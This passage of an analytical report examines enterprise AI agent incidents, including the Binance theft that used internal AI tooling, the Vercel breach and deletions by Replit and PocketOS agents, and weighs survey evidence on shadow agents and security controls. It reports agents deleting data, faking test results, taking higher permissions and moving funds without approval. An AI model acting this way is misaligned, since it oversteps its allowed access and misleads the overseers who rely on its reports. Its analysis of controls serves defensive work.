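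The dispute shows how much a survey answer can depend on what the respondent thinks caused an incident. In January 2026, an AWS engineer who blamed Kiro would have reported an agent incident, while a colleague who blamed the role might have reported none. Both could have said yes to Token's wording, "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", because of a different outage. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. It was far more serious than the one in December, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software rather than an AI agent.

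### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In its initial report five days later, Binance (2026) put the amount stolen at about $6.34 billion and said that it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

The attackers had been preparing since June. An engineer on Binance's wallet team used a search engine to look for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware, according to Constantin (2026), in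 *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and an AI tool belonging to Binance to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. The AI tool helped them move from one employee's computer to others, but the transfers relied on the script and the credentials.

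Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. This could mean that they tampered with the tool, or that they used it through the engineer's computer as if they were him. In the second case, the tool may have worked as designed. Constantin doesn't explain what the tool was allowed to do or how independently it worked, so it may have been simpler than an agent. Binance is keeping some technical details confidential to avoid helping other attackers.

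The Binance hack fits best among cases in which an outsider steers a company's AI, although it could also be grouped with stolen access. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, describes the AI tool as the only new element. He lists the others as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He called the hack the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools.

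Segal's list is also a reason not to attribute the whole $6.3 billion loss to the company's own AI. The loss also resulted from five months of deception and theft by attackers who already controlled a computer inside the company and had shown that they could get in by other means. They might have reached the two developers without the AI tool, only more slowly.

### Access granted to an outside tool

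In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach that is a clearer case of misused access. An employee had given Context.ai, an outside AI tool, access to Vercel's systems. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* reports that attackers compromised the tool and used its access to get into Vercel.

The attackers could have done the same through a compromised calendar app with the same access, because the attack didn't rely on a model misunderstanding anything. The case is relevant to AI agents because they need access to be useful, and an employee who connects one may give a way in to attackers who compromise its supplier.

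If Vercel's security team hadn't known about the connection, the breach would also illustrate the risk from shadow agents. None of the other four cases clearly does. Replit's, PocketOS's and Amazon's agents were working for people who had chosen to use them, and Binance describes its tool as internal. Clear examples may be scarce partly because people are unlikely to name an agent in an incident report if they don't know it exists.

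In 2026, agents that AI developers were testing also reached outside organisations. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) describes one such case from July. The agents did not belong to the organisations they reached.

### What IBM counts

None of these five cases is a clear example of prompt injection. IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute researches, contains some evidence of losses from prompt injection.

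The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations, more than 20% of which reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), compared with 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2025). *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) puts the average loss from prompt injection attacks at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for data breaches in general. It does not state how many cases the prompt injection average includes. About 120 organisations reported any breach of their AI, so the average may be based on only a few cases, but it does show that some organisations have put a cost on prompt injection attacks.

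IBM defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. This excludes an agent's own mistakes, such as the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but includes attacks on AI systems that aren't agents. For example, even a chatbot with no tools could be the target of model inversion, in which an attacker studies a model's answers to work out what was in its training data. Model inversion was the most expensive kind of attack in the report, with an average loss of $6.07 million.

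The 20% is also a share of 602 organisations that all had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's release. To get a rate for organisations in general, we would have to multiply it by the share that have a breach in a year, which a study of breached organisations can't provide. If that share were 10%, about 2% of organisations would have had an AI-related breach, and if it were 40%, about 8% would have. Even if every organisation had a breach, the rate would be only a little over 20%, far below the 65% in the Token survey. The two figures don't contradict each other, though, because Token's respondents could also count mistakes, disruptions and costs that involved no attack.

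The causes IBM reports look more like the Vercel case than the PocketOS case. The most common were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and cloud misconfigurations (27% each). IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses around the AI rather than flaws in a particular model. It also found that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches, because only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so most of those affected would probably have lacked them anyway.

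IBM's headline gives a different figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". This means that attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people with deepfakes and to produce malware.

### What Verizon counts

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches draws on far more cases. The 2026 edition covers 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Verdict. Its data come from 2025 (Verizon, 2026), so the PocketOS, Vercel and Binance cases are too recent to appear.

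The AI section of Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers attackers and employees. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) describes Verizon's research with Anthropic on 793 attackers and groups of attackers. The median one used AI for 15 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45% and that more data leaked as a result. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot may well leak data, but an AI agent didn't cause the leak.

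None of the headline findings in that release is a count of incidents involving companies' own agents. Verizon writes that 31% of breaches start with the exploitation of software flaws "in an AI world", which could easily be mistaken for such a count. The 31% covers every breach that starts this way, whether or not AI was involved.

Agents may have played a part in some of the 22,000 breaches without showing up in the published categories. Verizon's main findings sort breaches by how the attackers got in, such as through software flaws, stolen credentials or third parties. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, and a breach like Vercel's would probably fall into that group. A stolen API key would probably count as a stolen credential, whether it belonged to an agent or to a backup program. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would not be a confirmed breach by Verizon's definition,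 because no unauthorised person obtained the data.

### Databases of AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. It counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development or use has led to harm, so a warning about possible harm doesn't qualify. This definition includes agents' own mistakes, which IBM's leaves out, but it also includes criminals' use of AI. For example, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) qualifies as an incident because attackers' agents exploited software flaws and harmed companies.

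At least one entry in the monitor describes a survey rather than a single event. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) covers a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity security software. SailPoint found that 80% of companies using AI agents had seen unexpected behaviour, including unauthorised access to systems. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to check vendors' surveys would therefore be including at least one vendor's survey in the count.

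The OECD's summaries are AI-generated, and it warns readers not to treat the information as its official view. Its entry on Replit gives "permanent data loss" as one reason for classifying the event as an incident, although Lemkin got his data back. The event would still qualify without permanent loss, but a researcher who relied on the entry would overstate the damage.

Halamish and Tokarev looked for agent cases in 7,246 records from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, the security press, safety research and online discussions, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases relevant to companies in which an agent caused damage, about 5% of the records. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of these cases.

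They also sort cases by the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | Wiped databases, files and cloud systems |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 | An agent taking a developer's higher permissions to finish a task |
| Service and physical disruption | 30 | Cloud outages, stalled robotaxis |
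| Silent loss of integrity | 23 | Invented records, faked test results |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 | Published customer records, leaked keys |
| Financial harm | 19 | Runaway bills, trading losses |

These add up to 218, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188. Some cases may have been left unsorted, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

Some entries in the table are not security incidents. Three companies or developers ran up bills of $47,000 because their agents got stuck in loops, and a trading agent lost 62% of its money in 17 days. These failures were expensive, but a financial loss doesn't by itself endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Other cases rest on one person's report. A user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained on the software site GitHub that the agent had moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to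 the dollar, between two of the user's own trading wallets without permission. If it happened as described, this was a small but clear scope violation.

The study is also unclear about causes. In one place it attributes a leak of 3.7 million customer records to the retailer Sears' AI chatbot, but further down it describes a publicly accessible database or API connected to a customer service system. If someone left a database open to the internet, the chatbot may only have produced some of the conversations stored in it.

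Even so, the study's dates are useful. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but users may also have become more willing to report such cases, and journalists more interested in them, after a few became famous.

### Why so few cases become public

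In the Token survey, about 272 of 418 respondents reported an agent incident at their organisation over roughly the year 2025. That is ten times the 27 public cases that Halamish and Tokarev found worldwide for the first 11 months of that year. The contrast would hardly change if we used the 47% that the Cloud Security Alliance found in the Zenity survey.

Many incidents are too small for outsiders to notice. If an agent prints a secret key in a log and a developer replaces the key that afternoon, the company has little to announce, but a survey respondent can still count the incident. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the December interruption, and the public might never have heard of Kiro's alleged role if four people hadn't spoken to a newspaper.

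Companies also keep larger incidents quiet when they can. Halamish and Tokarev believe, partly from conversations with Cyera's customers, that firms under-report data exposure and poor access controls in particular. Cyera sells protection against such problems, so it would benefit if the unreported share were large. But the cases that became public support the general point. PocketOS's founder spoke publicly about the deletion, and Lemkin, a Replit customer, had good reason to complain. A company whose own staff misconfigured its agent has nobody else to blame and usually less to gain from speaking publicly.

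Employees also have reasons not to report incidents. Segal points out that someone who ran a fake recruiter's test on a work laptop can't report it without admitting to a job search. He doesn't suggest that this happened at Binance. An employee who connected an unapproved agent to the company's files and then saw it delete some would face the same problem.

Investigators may also miss the agent's role. Hours after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* named a compromised engineer's laptop as the likely way in and did not mention an AI tool. The fuller report mentioned the tool four days later. Binance had billions of dollars at stake and could afford a thorough investigation. A smaller company might have stopped investigating once it found the compromised laptop, and its case would have been recorded as ordinary malware.

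The law requires organisations to report only some of these incidents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to report breaches of personal data to a regulator, unless the breaches pose little risk to people. The NIS 2 Directive covers significant incidents at organisations in certain sectors. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that they consider material to investors. The EU's AI Act also requires serious incidents to be reported, but this duty applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, and ordinary coding agents are not in that class.

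An agent that deletes a company's source code might fall under none of these rules. The code contains no personal data, the company may be outside the listed sectors, and a week of lost work is rarely material to investors. When a company does have to report an incident, the report often goes to a regulator and not to the public. The European data protection and NIS 2 duties also apply whether or not an agent was involved, so a published total of reported breaches won't show how many involved agents.

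These filters multiply. Suppose agents are involved in 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are serious enough to report or to interest outsiders. Investigators connect 50 of those to an agent, and 10 of the 50 become public with the agent named. That is 1% of the original incidents. The numbers are invented, but none is extreme, and a confidential survey could in principle pick up many of the other 990.

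Nobody knows what fraction of incidents becomes public, so the public record is compatible with a true rate of 65%, 47% or much less. The small number of public cases would be just as easy to explain if half of the incidents that Token's respondents reported were really failures of ordinary scripts.

One reliable example is enough to show that a type of incident can happen. Replit's chief executive acknowledged that its agent had deleted live data, and Vercel was breached through access granted to an outside AI tool. Ten more examples of each would do little to establish the risk to a typical company.

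The mix of public cases also doesn't show which kinds of incident are most common. In Halamish and Tokarev's table, deletions outnumber exposures of data and secrets by about three to one, but in the Token survey, data exposure or mishandling was the most frequent consequence. Part of the difference must come from the categories, since the survey's includes mishandling, which is unlikely to make the news if no outsider sees it. Visibility probably matters too, because a company notices within minutes that its database is gone but may take months to discover that someone has copied it.

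## Why do firms keep finding agents they did not know about?

None of the well-documented public cases clearly involves a shadow agent. But in the Token survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident that they could see which agents were running. The Cloud Security Alliance argues in its press release that the high number of "undiscovered AI agents contradicts this perception."

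The survey couldn't measure undiscovered agents, though, because nobody can report an agent they haven't found. The release's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, is flawed for the same reason. A bank that found one in March 2025 and shut it down counts towards the 82% even if it had no others by January, while a bank that never looked is in the other 18%, however many unknown agents it has.

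The exact question is unpublished, but Simko describes the discoveries as agents or autonomous workflows that someone created without the knowledge of the "security, IT, or governance teams". It's unclear whether all three teams had to be unaware. If an IT department approved a scheduling agent and never told the security team, a security manager could count it as a discovery even though an IT manager at the same company could not. As with the incidents, some of the discoveries may have been ordinary scripts. A respondent who made only one discovery may have found a single agent or a few hundred in one sweep.

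Respondents most often found shadow agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for large language models (47%), where employees can build custom assistants and plugins. Software services with built-in automation (40%) and workflows created by developers (40%) came next. The Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up article, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), points out that approved agents are spreading in the same places. A security team therefore can't find shadow agents just by looking for unfamiliar software, because someone may have built a new agent on a platform the company approved years ago.

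### Is it a contradiction?

At least half of the respondents must have been highly confident and also found an unknown agent, because the two groups add up to 150% of the sample:

68 + 82 − 100 = 50

The overlap could be as high as 68% if every confident respondent had found an agent they did not know about. The alliance hasn't published the actual overlap, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

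| Highly confident and found an unknown agent | Share of the confident who found one | Share of everyone else who found one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the sample (the minimum) | 74% | 100% |
| 56% (if confidence made no difference) | 82% | 82% |
| 68% (the maximum) | 100% | 44% |

So the confident respondents may have found unknown agents more or less often than the rest. Finding them several times is harder to reconcile with high confidence, but as few as 9% of respondents may have reported both, since 68% and 41% add up to 109%.

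The two answers may not conflict, depending on what respondents meant by visibility. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes "operational visibility", a reasonable sense of what is running, from "assurance-grade oversight", which requires confidence that the organisation has identified every agent and set limits for it. A manager who knows about 95 of a company's 100 agents has good operational visibility but could still discover the other five later. The distinction is sensible, and it weakens the article's opening claim that organisations say they have visibility but "the data says otherwise."

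Finding unknown agents can give a firm good reason for confidence. Suppose a retailer bought a scanning tool in June 2025, found 40 unknown agents that month and has scanned every week since. In January 2026, its security manager could truthfully report high confidence and also say that the firm had found an unknown agent in the past year.

In the May webinar, Token's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, said that many security leaders first answer "yes" when asked about visibility, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper, according to Token Security's summary. They can see company-approved AI systems but miss coding agents on individual computers, experiments, and automations employees made for themselves. This is a vendor's impression from conversations, not a measurement, but it is plausible because people judge their coverage by the agents they can think of.

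The alliance could answer part of the question by publishing the overlap. It would also help to know when and how respondents made their latest discovery, and how long the agent had been running. Finding an agent in a weekly scan three days after its creation is a sign of good visibility, while an auditor finding one by chance after a year is a sign of poor visibility.

Even with those answers, a company wouldn't know how many agents remain hidden. It can estimate that number by searching in two independent ways, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose a search of login records finds 80 agents, a search of software bills finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The login search found 48 of the 60 billed agents, or 80%. If it found about 80% of all agents, the total is probably about 100. The two searches together found 92, so about eight would remain hidden. The estimate will be too low if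 both searches miss some agents for the same reason, as they might with a free tool on someone's laptop.

### Other surveys of hidden AI

For a November report, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. According to Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, 99% had found "ungoverned AI" in their environment in the past year, but only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. So at least 90% found some without being able to both discover and classify it automatically. They may have taken an inventory by hand, heard about a tool from a colleague or noticed an odd bill. This weakens the idea that most discoveries come from systematic scanning, although some of these firms may have tools that find AI automatically and leave the classifying to people.

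The 99% doesn't mean that the problem has grown since the Token survey, because it refers to ungoverned AI rather than unknown agents, and AI includes more than agents. A chatbot that half the office uses openly could count as ungoverned AI if nobody has written rules for it. The respondents were also unusually heavy users, since 99% reported using agents in software development.

In AvePoint's survey, 21.1% of respondents did not know whether staff were building agents with unapproved tools. For generative AI assistants, the equivalent share was 17.6%, up from 6.3% in 2025. AvePoint concludes that the "observability" of agents "is collapsing", but it gives no earlier figure for agents, so its figures show a trend only for assistants. That rise may also be partly due to managers becoming more realistic about what they know, if some who would have answered "no" in 2025 are now less sure.

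AvePoint also found that about 76.5% of respondents were very or extremely confident that their organisation could detect shadow agents. This doesn't conflict with the 21.1%, since the two groups add up to less than 100% and may not overlap. Respondents also estimated that about a third of employees had access to unapproved tools for creating agents. Many organisations seem to know roughly how common these tools are without knowing what employees have built with them.

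### How an agent goes missing

At the invented internet provider, a billing clerk who is tired of chasing late payers turns on the automation feature in the company's invoicing software and sets up an agent to read overdue accounts and email reminders. The clerk doesn't need to buy anything or ask an engineer for help, so nobody outside the billing department hears about it. According to the alliance, other shadow agents start as plugins or as quick scripts that gain access to several systems.

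The agent needs a way to log in, and the clerk gives it the billing department's shared account, which can also issue refunds. Such borrowing is common, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The release covers a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access software, paid for the survey. For their agents, 52% of organisations used "workload identities", which are accounts for software, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. These shares add up to 126%, so many organisations must use more than one arrangement. Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought that agents often receive more access than they need.

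The agent now sends its reminders, and the system's log attributes them to the billing account, as if a clerk had sent them. In the Aembit survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. The same share in the Token survey, which the alliance ran that month, had high confidence in their visibility, but the match is a coincidence and the results concern different abilities. A company may have a complete list of its agents and still be unable to tell which log entries are theirs. If an agent is missing from the list, the logs are one of the few places where someone might notice it, but its entries look like a clerk's.

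Palo Alto Networks found the same practice in software development. Riley reports that at 53% of organisations, logs record agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token, a key tied to one person's account. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, gives the 53% as a share of engineers. Riley's version fits the survey better because the respondents were security executives and practitioners. If the figure does count organisations, the practice may involve only a few engineers at each.

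The two accounts also differ slightly on the 40% in Pogorelec's title. Riley describes organisations that "are unable" to reconstruct what an agent did, while Pogorelec says they "have been unable" to, which could mean a single failure. With either wording, the 40% is milder than Gravitee's later result that only one in eight organisations could reconstruct what an agent did, but Gravitee's figure is for a full reconstruction after 30 days.

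A year later, the billing clerk takes a job elsewhere. If the agent had used the clerk's own account, the provider would probably have stopped it by closing that account, and someone might have asked why the reminders had stopped. The shared account stays open, so the agent keeps working, with no obvious new owner. In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents said security leads were mainly responsible for agents' identities and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Only 9% named the team that manages identities and access for the rest of the company.

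A firm could still discover the agent by routinely rotating its credentials, which means replacing them at intervals so that old copies stop working. An agent that suddenly can't log in tends to attract attention. But in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Aembit, a third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation rotated agents' credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that AI workflows can create and use credentials quickly, so a single forgotten agent may leave several behind.

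Even someone who finds the agent may hesitate to cut it off. Revoking a credential can disrupt other services that depend on it, as Pogorelec notes. The provider may have no record of which services those are, so it is easier to leave the shared account alone. Whoever later reports the agent will call it unknown, although people in the billing department may once have known about it.

### Retirement debt

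The alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the risk that builds up when agents remain after their intended use ends and keep their permissions and credentials. The billing agent would add to this debt once the provider stopped needing its reminders. Approved agents can add to it too. In Simko's example, an agent that posed little risk in January has access to a live database by December, long after its creator has forgotten it or left.

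Unneeded agents accumulate even when a company shuts down many of them. Suppose a company creates ten agents a month, needs each one for six months, and then remembers to shut down half of them. After two years, it has 60 agents in use and 90 that nobody needs. The number in use stays at 60, while the number of unneeded agents grows by five every month.

In the Token survey, 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that their organisation fully retired agents it no longer needed. More respondents reported managing the earlier stages of an agent's life: 52% had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents, 59% clearly documented what agents were for, and 68% reviewed permissions periodically.

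Some firms outside the 21% may still shut down their old agents informally. At a small company, for example, a developer may simply delete an agent when a project ends. But if informal habits worked well, more than 19% would presumably have been highly confident of the result. The remaining 81% may include many who were moderately confident, but the alliance's summary doesn't show how many.

At least 49% of respondents (68 − 19) were highly confident that they could see their agents but not that old ones were gone. These answers are compatible, because seeing an agent run doesn't show whether anyone still needs it. An agent that produces a report every night looks equally busy whether ten people read the report or none do, and only someone who knows the agent's purpose can tell the difference. Similarly, someone reviewing permissions can check whether the agent's access matches its job but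 may not know that the job no longer exists.

Shadow agents are especially likely to add to the debt because, as the Cloud Security Alliance observes, an organisation is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally took on.

### Do unknown agents cause incidents?

Infosecurity Magazine says that security teams can't protect agents they don't know about, and that this "has already resulted in cybersecurity incidents." Neither the magazine nor the alliance, in its public summaries, gives an example or figure for the link between unknown agents and incidents.

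The Token survey's totals don't show whether organisations that had found unknown agents were more likely to have had an incident. Since 82% of respondents had found an unknown agent and 65% had had an incident, at least 47% must have had both (82 + 65 − 100), whether or not the two are related. The incident rate among those who had found an unknown agent could have been as high as 79%, if none of the other respondents had an incident, or as low as 57%, if all of them did.

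Even if companies that discover unknown agents have more incidents, those agents did not necessarily cause the incidents. An incident can lead a company to discover an agent, since investigators who trace a leak may find a workflow that nobody had listed. Companies with more agents are also likely to have more incidents and to discover more unknown agents.

Other surveys come closer to the question but don't answer it. AvePoint counts the creation of a "shadow" AI identity as a breach in itself, so its 30.1% figure links these identities to incidents by definition. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of respondents reported that someone had copied governed data into ungoverned AI tools. This could plausibly lead to a leak, but the person might have used a chatbot rather than an agent.

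Just over half of the organisations in the Token survey let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review riskier actions. The alliance reasonably argues that unknown agents should be more dangerous, because a firm can't require human approval for an agent it doesn't know about. But many unknown agents may do small jobs with little access, while companies connect their approved agents to the systems that matter most.

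To compare the risks of known and unknown agents, researchers would need to record whether the security team knew about each agent before its incident, and what share of all agents was unknown. If unknown agents made up a fifth of a company's agents and accounted for a fifth of its incidents, they would be no riskier than known ones. If they accounted for three-fifths of the incidents, they would have six times as many incidents per agent as known ones.

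## Which controls reduce incidents, and what is the evidence?

Most of the controls that experts recommend for AI agents existed before agents did. In a paper for companies that deploy agents, OpenAI lists identity and access management and secure software development among the ideas that security leaders should already know. Each control protects against some causes of incidents but not others.

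Suppose the invented internet provider builds an agent that searches its customer database every night for people who appear twice, merges the two records and deletes the spare one. The agent could merge two different customers called Maria Silva. A fraudster could type instructions for the agent into the notes on an account. A thief could copy the agent's key, or the provider could forget about the agent once the duplicates are gone.

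### Eight controls on one agent

An inventory lists the company's agents, with the purpose, access and owner of each. The entry for this agent names the head of the database team, who must confirm every six months that it is still needed. This keeps the agent from being forgotten and gives investigators a contact, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does.

A separate identity avoids the problems of sharing the billing clerk's account, because the provider can recognise the agent's changes in the logs and cut off only the agent's access. The provider can also issue a credential that expires after an hour, so a copy in an old log file no longer works. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 81% of respondents to the alliance's survey for Aembit said prompt manipulation could expose credentials or tokens. But a separate identity doesn't make the agent less likely to make mistakes, and the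 fraudster's note would work just as well.

Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, whoever controls it. The agent needs access to names, addresses and account numbers, and permission to change customer records. It doesn't need to see bank details, drop whole tables or open other databases. Once an administrator sets those permissions, the database blocks everything else, whether the request comes from a model's mistake, a manipulated model or someone with a stolen key. Without such limits, the Cloud Security Alliance warns, one unintended action can cascade through every system the agent can reach. Least privilege doesn't stop the agent from wrongly merging the two Marias' records, because merging records is part of its job.

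A provider can require human approval for some agent actions. For example, an agent might automatically merge records with the same name, address and date of birth, and leave the rest to a clerk. IBM's *A guide to agentic AI security* describes some variants, including agents that continue other tasks while they wait for an answer and agents that ask only about high-risk steps. Human approval is hard to sustain when there are many requests. If a company has 1,000 agents that each ask five questions a day, and each answer takes a minute, approval takes about 83 hours of work a day. People who approve requests all day also tend to stop reading them. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) similarly describes human approval as a common measure that is not always recommended once companies run thousands of agents.

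Automatic blocking does not need a clerk, so it can stop a runaway agent at three in the morning. For example, software between the agent and the database could reject any merge after the 200th in an hour. But blocking stops only the actions someone thought to forbid, and it also stops legitimate work. If the provider buys a competitor and imports 5,000 duplicate customers, the agent will hit its limit every hour until someone raises it.

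Logging helps the provider spot and undo problems, though it doesn't directly prevent them. A good log records which agent changed which record, when, and what the record contained before. In the Zenity survey, 58% of organisations needed five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. In five hours, an agent making 200 merges an hour could make 1,000 bad ones. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because it could then alter the evidence of its own mistakes.

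Isolation, or sandboxing, means running the agent in a closed environment. Here it would work on a copy of the database with no connection to the live one or to the internet. The fraudster's note might still cause it to collect customers' details, but it would have nowhere to send them. A fixed script could check the proposed merges in the morning and apply them. Isolation fails if the agent can find a credential for the live system, as happened at PocketOS.

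Backups help when other controls have failed. If the agent ruins the provider's records, the provider can restore last night's copy, as long as the agent's credential doesn't also give it access to the backups and someone has practised restoring them. Backups can't undo a data leak. John Peluso, AvePoint's chief technology officer, says recovery is one of the foundations companies need because he considers some mistakes "inevitable".

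### What companies do now

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 53% of respondents to the Token survey said their agents act alone on low-risk tasks and need human review for riskier actions. Another 24% have a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. That may be consistent with the Token survey, in which 66% of respondents (53 + 13) let agents act alone at least some of the time.

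In the alliance's survey, 38% of organisations said they require human approval when an agent tries to exceed its scope, 24% require the action to be logged, and 11% block it automatically. If the provider's agent tried to read bank details, a logging requirement alone would not stop it. The release does not account for the other 27% of organisations.

Although 66% of organisations have clear guardrails defining what agents may do, only 49% either block an out-of-scope action or hold it for approval. At least 17% must therefore have defined boundaries that an agent can cross without being stopped. Simko adds that only 16% monitor agents continuously and in real time, while most check periodically. If the provider reads its logs every Monday, it will not notice a bad merge on Tuesday for six days.

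Limits on agents' access are often loose too. In EMA's survey for Cequence, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% gave agents the least access they needed, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying the limit that would justify their confidence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports from the same survey that 34.2% check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act. The others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once and left in place. While 54.5% enforced a rule that every agent must have a separate identity, another 32.2% had the rule but enforced it unevenly.

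AvePoint found that 95.5% of organisations had taken at least one step in response to their security concerns about agents. The most common steps were adding human approval (54.8%) and training employees (51.6%). But the steps also included delaying or cancelling the rollout of agents, which does not control agents that are already running.

We also can't tell from AvePoint's total whether the countermeasures worked. Since 88.4% of the same organisations had at least one of the seven kinds of event, at least 84% had both an event and a countermeasure. Many probably adopted the countermeasure because of the event.

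### Do companies with these controls have fewer incidents?

The best-documented comparison is in VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, which reports on its June 2026 survey of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. Incidents or near misses occurred at 47 of the 74 organisations where at least some agents shared credentials (63.5%), compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own identity (40.9%).

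The gap is 23 percentage points, but 22 is a very small group. The usual 95% interval for the difference is:

0.226 ± 1.96 × √(0.635 × 0.365 / 74 + 0.409 × 0.591 / 22) ≈ 0.226 ± 0.233

The interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 46 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. If one fewer of the 22 had reported an event, the interval would have excluded zero. VentureBeat writes that the gap "suggests significance", which is a little too strong, but it also warns that an association doesn't prove causation and that its sample is self-selected. Self-selection adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

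The groups are also less clearly separated than they appear. About 34 respondents said that every agent had its own identity, but only 22 are in that group. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the other 12 presumably also said that some of their agents shared credentials, even though the two answers contradict each other.

Larger companies might be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents. VentureBeat found a rate of 49% at organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones. Its percentages imply that 35 of the 107 were in the larger group. In the most extreme case, all 35 shared credentials, and size alone would give the 74 sharers a rate of:

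(35 × 0.63 + 39 × 0.49) / 74 ≈ 56%

The other 22 would have 49%. Size in these two bands can therefore explain at most about 7 of the 23 points. VentureBeat also reports that the gap was concentrated among the smaller organisations, which is further evidence against size as the main explanation. But this also means there was little sign of a benefit at larger companies, where incidents were more common.

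A more serious problem is that VentureBeat's report doesn't compare companies with similar numbers of agents. A company with a handful of agents can easily give each one its own identity, and it has fewer agents that could go wrong. If each agent has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 10 agents has a 40% chance of at least one incident and a company with 20 has a 64% chance. Those are almost exactly VentureBeat's two rates, even though credentials make no difference in this example.

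Two-thirds of the events were near misses, and VentureBeat doesn't give the comparison for confirmed incidents alone. Including near misses could have hidden some of the benefit of separate identities, because a company that can tell its agents apart in the logs should notice more near misses and so report a higher rate.

VentureBeat's later article *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* puts the share of enterprises with a unique identity for each agent at 49%, up from 32%. The share with an incident or near miss was 53%, almost unchanged from 54% in June. Even if separate identities cut the rate by 23 points, a 17-point rise in their use would lower the overall rate by only about four points. Surveys of this size can't detect a change that small, so these results aren't evidence against separate identities.

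### A larger gap, from a company that sells the remedy

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports a much larger difference. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. Both rates include suspected incidents, which were a large share of the total. In the whole sample, 35% had a confirmed incident and 24% only suspected one.

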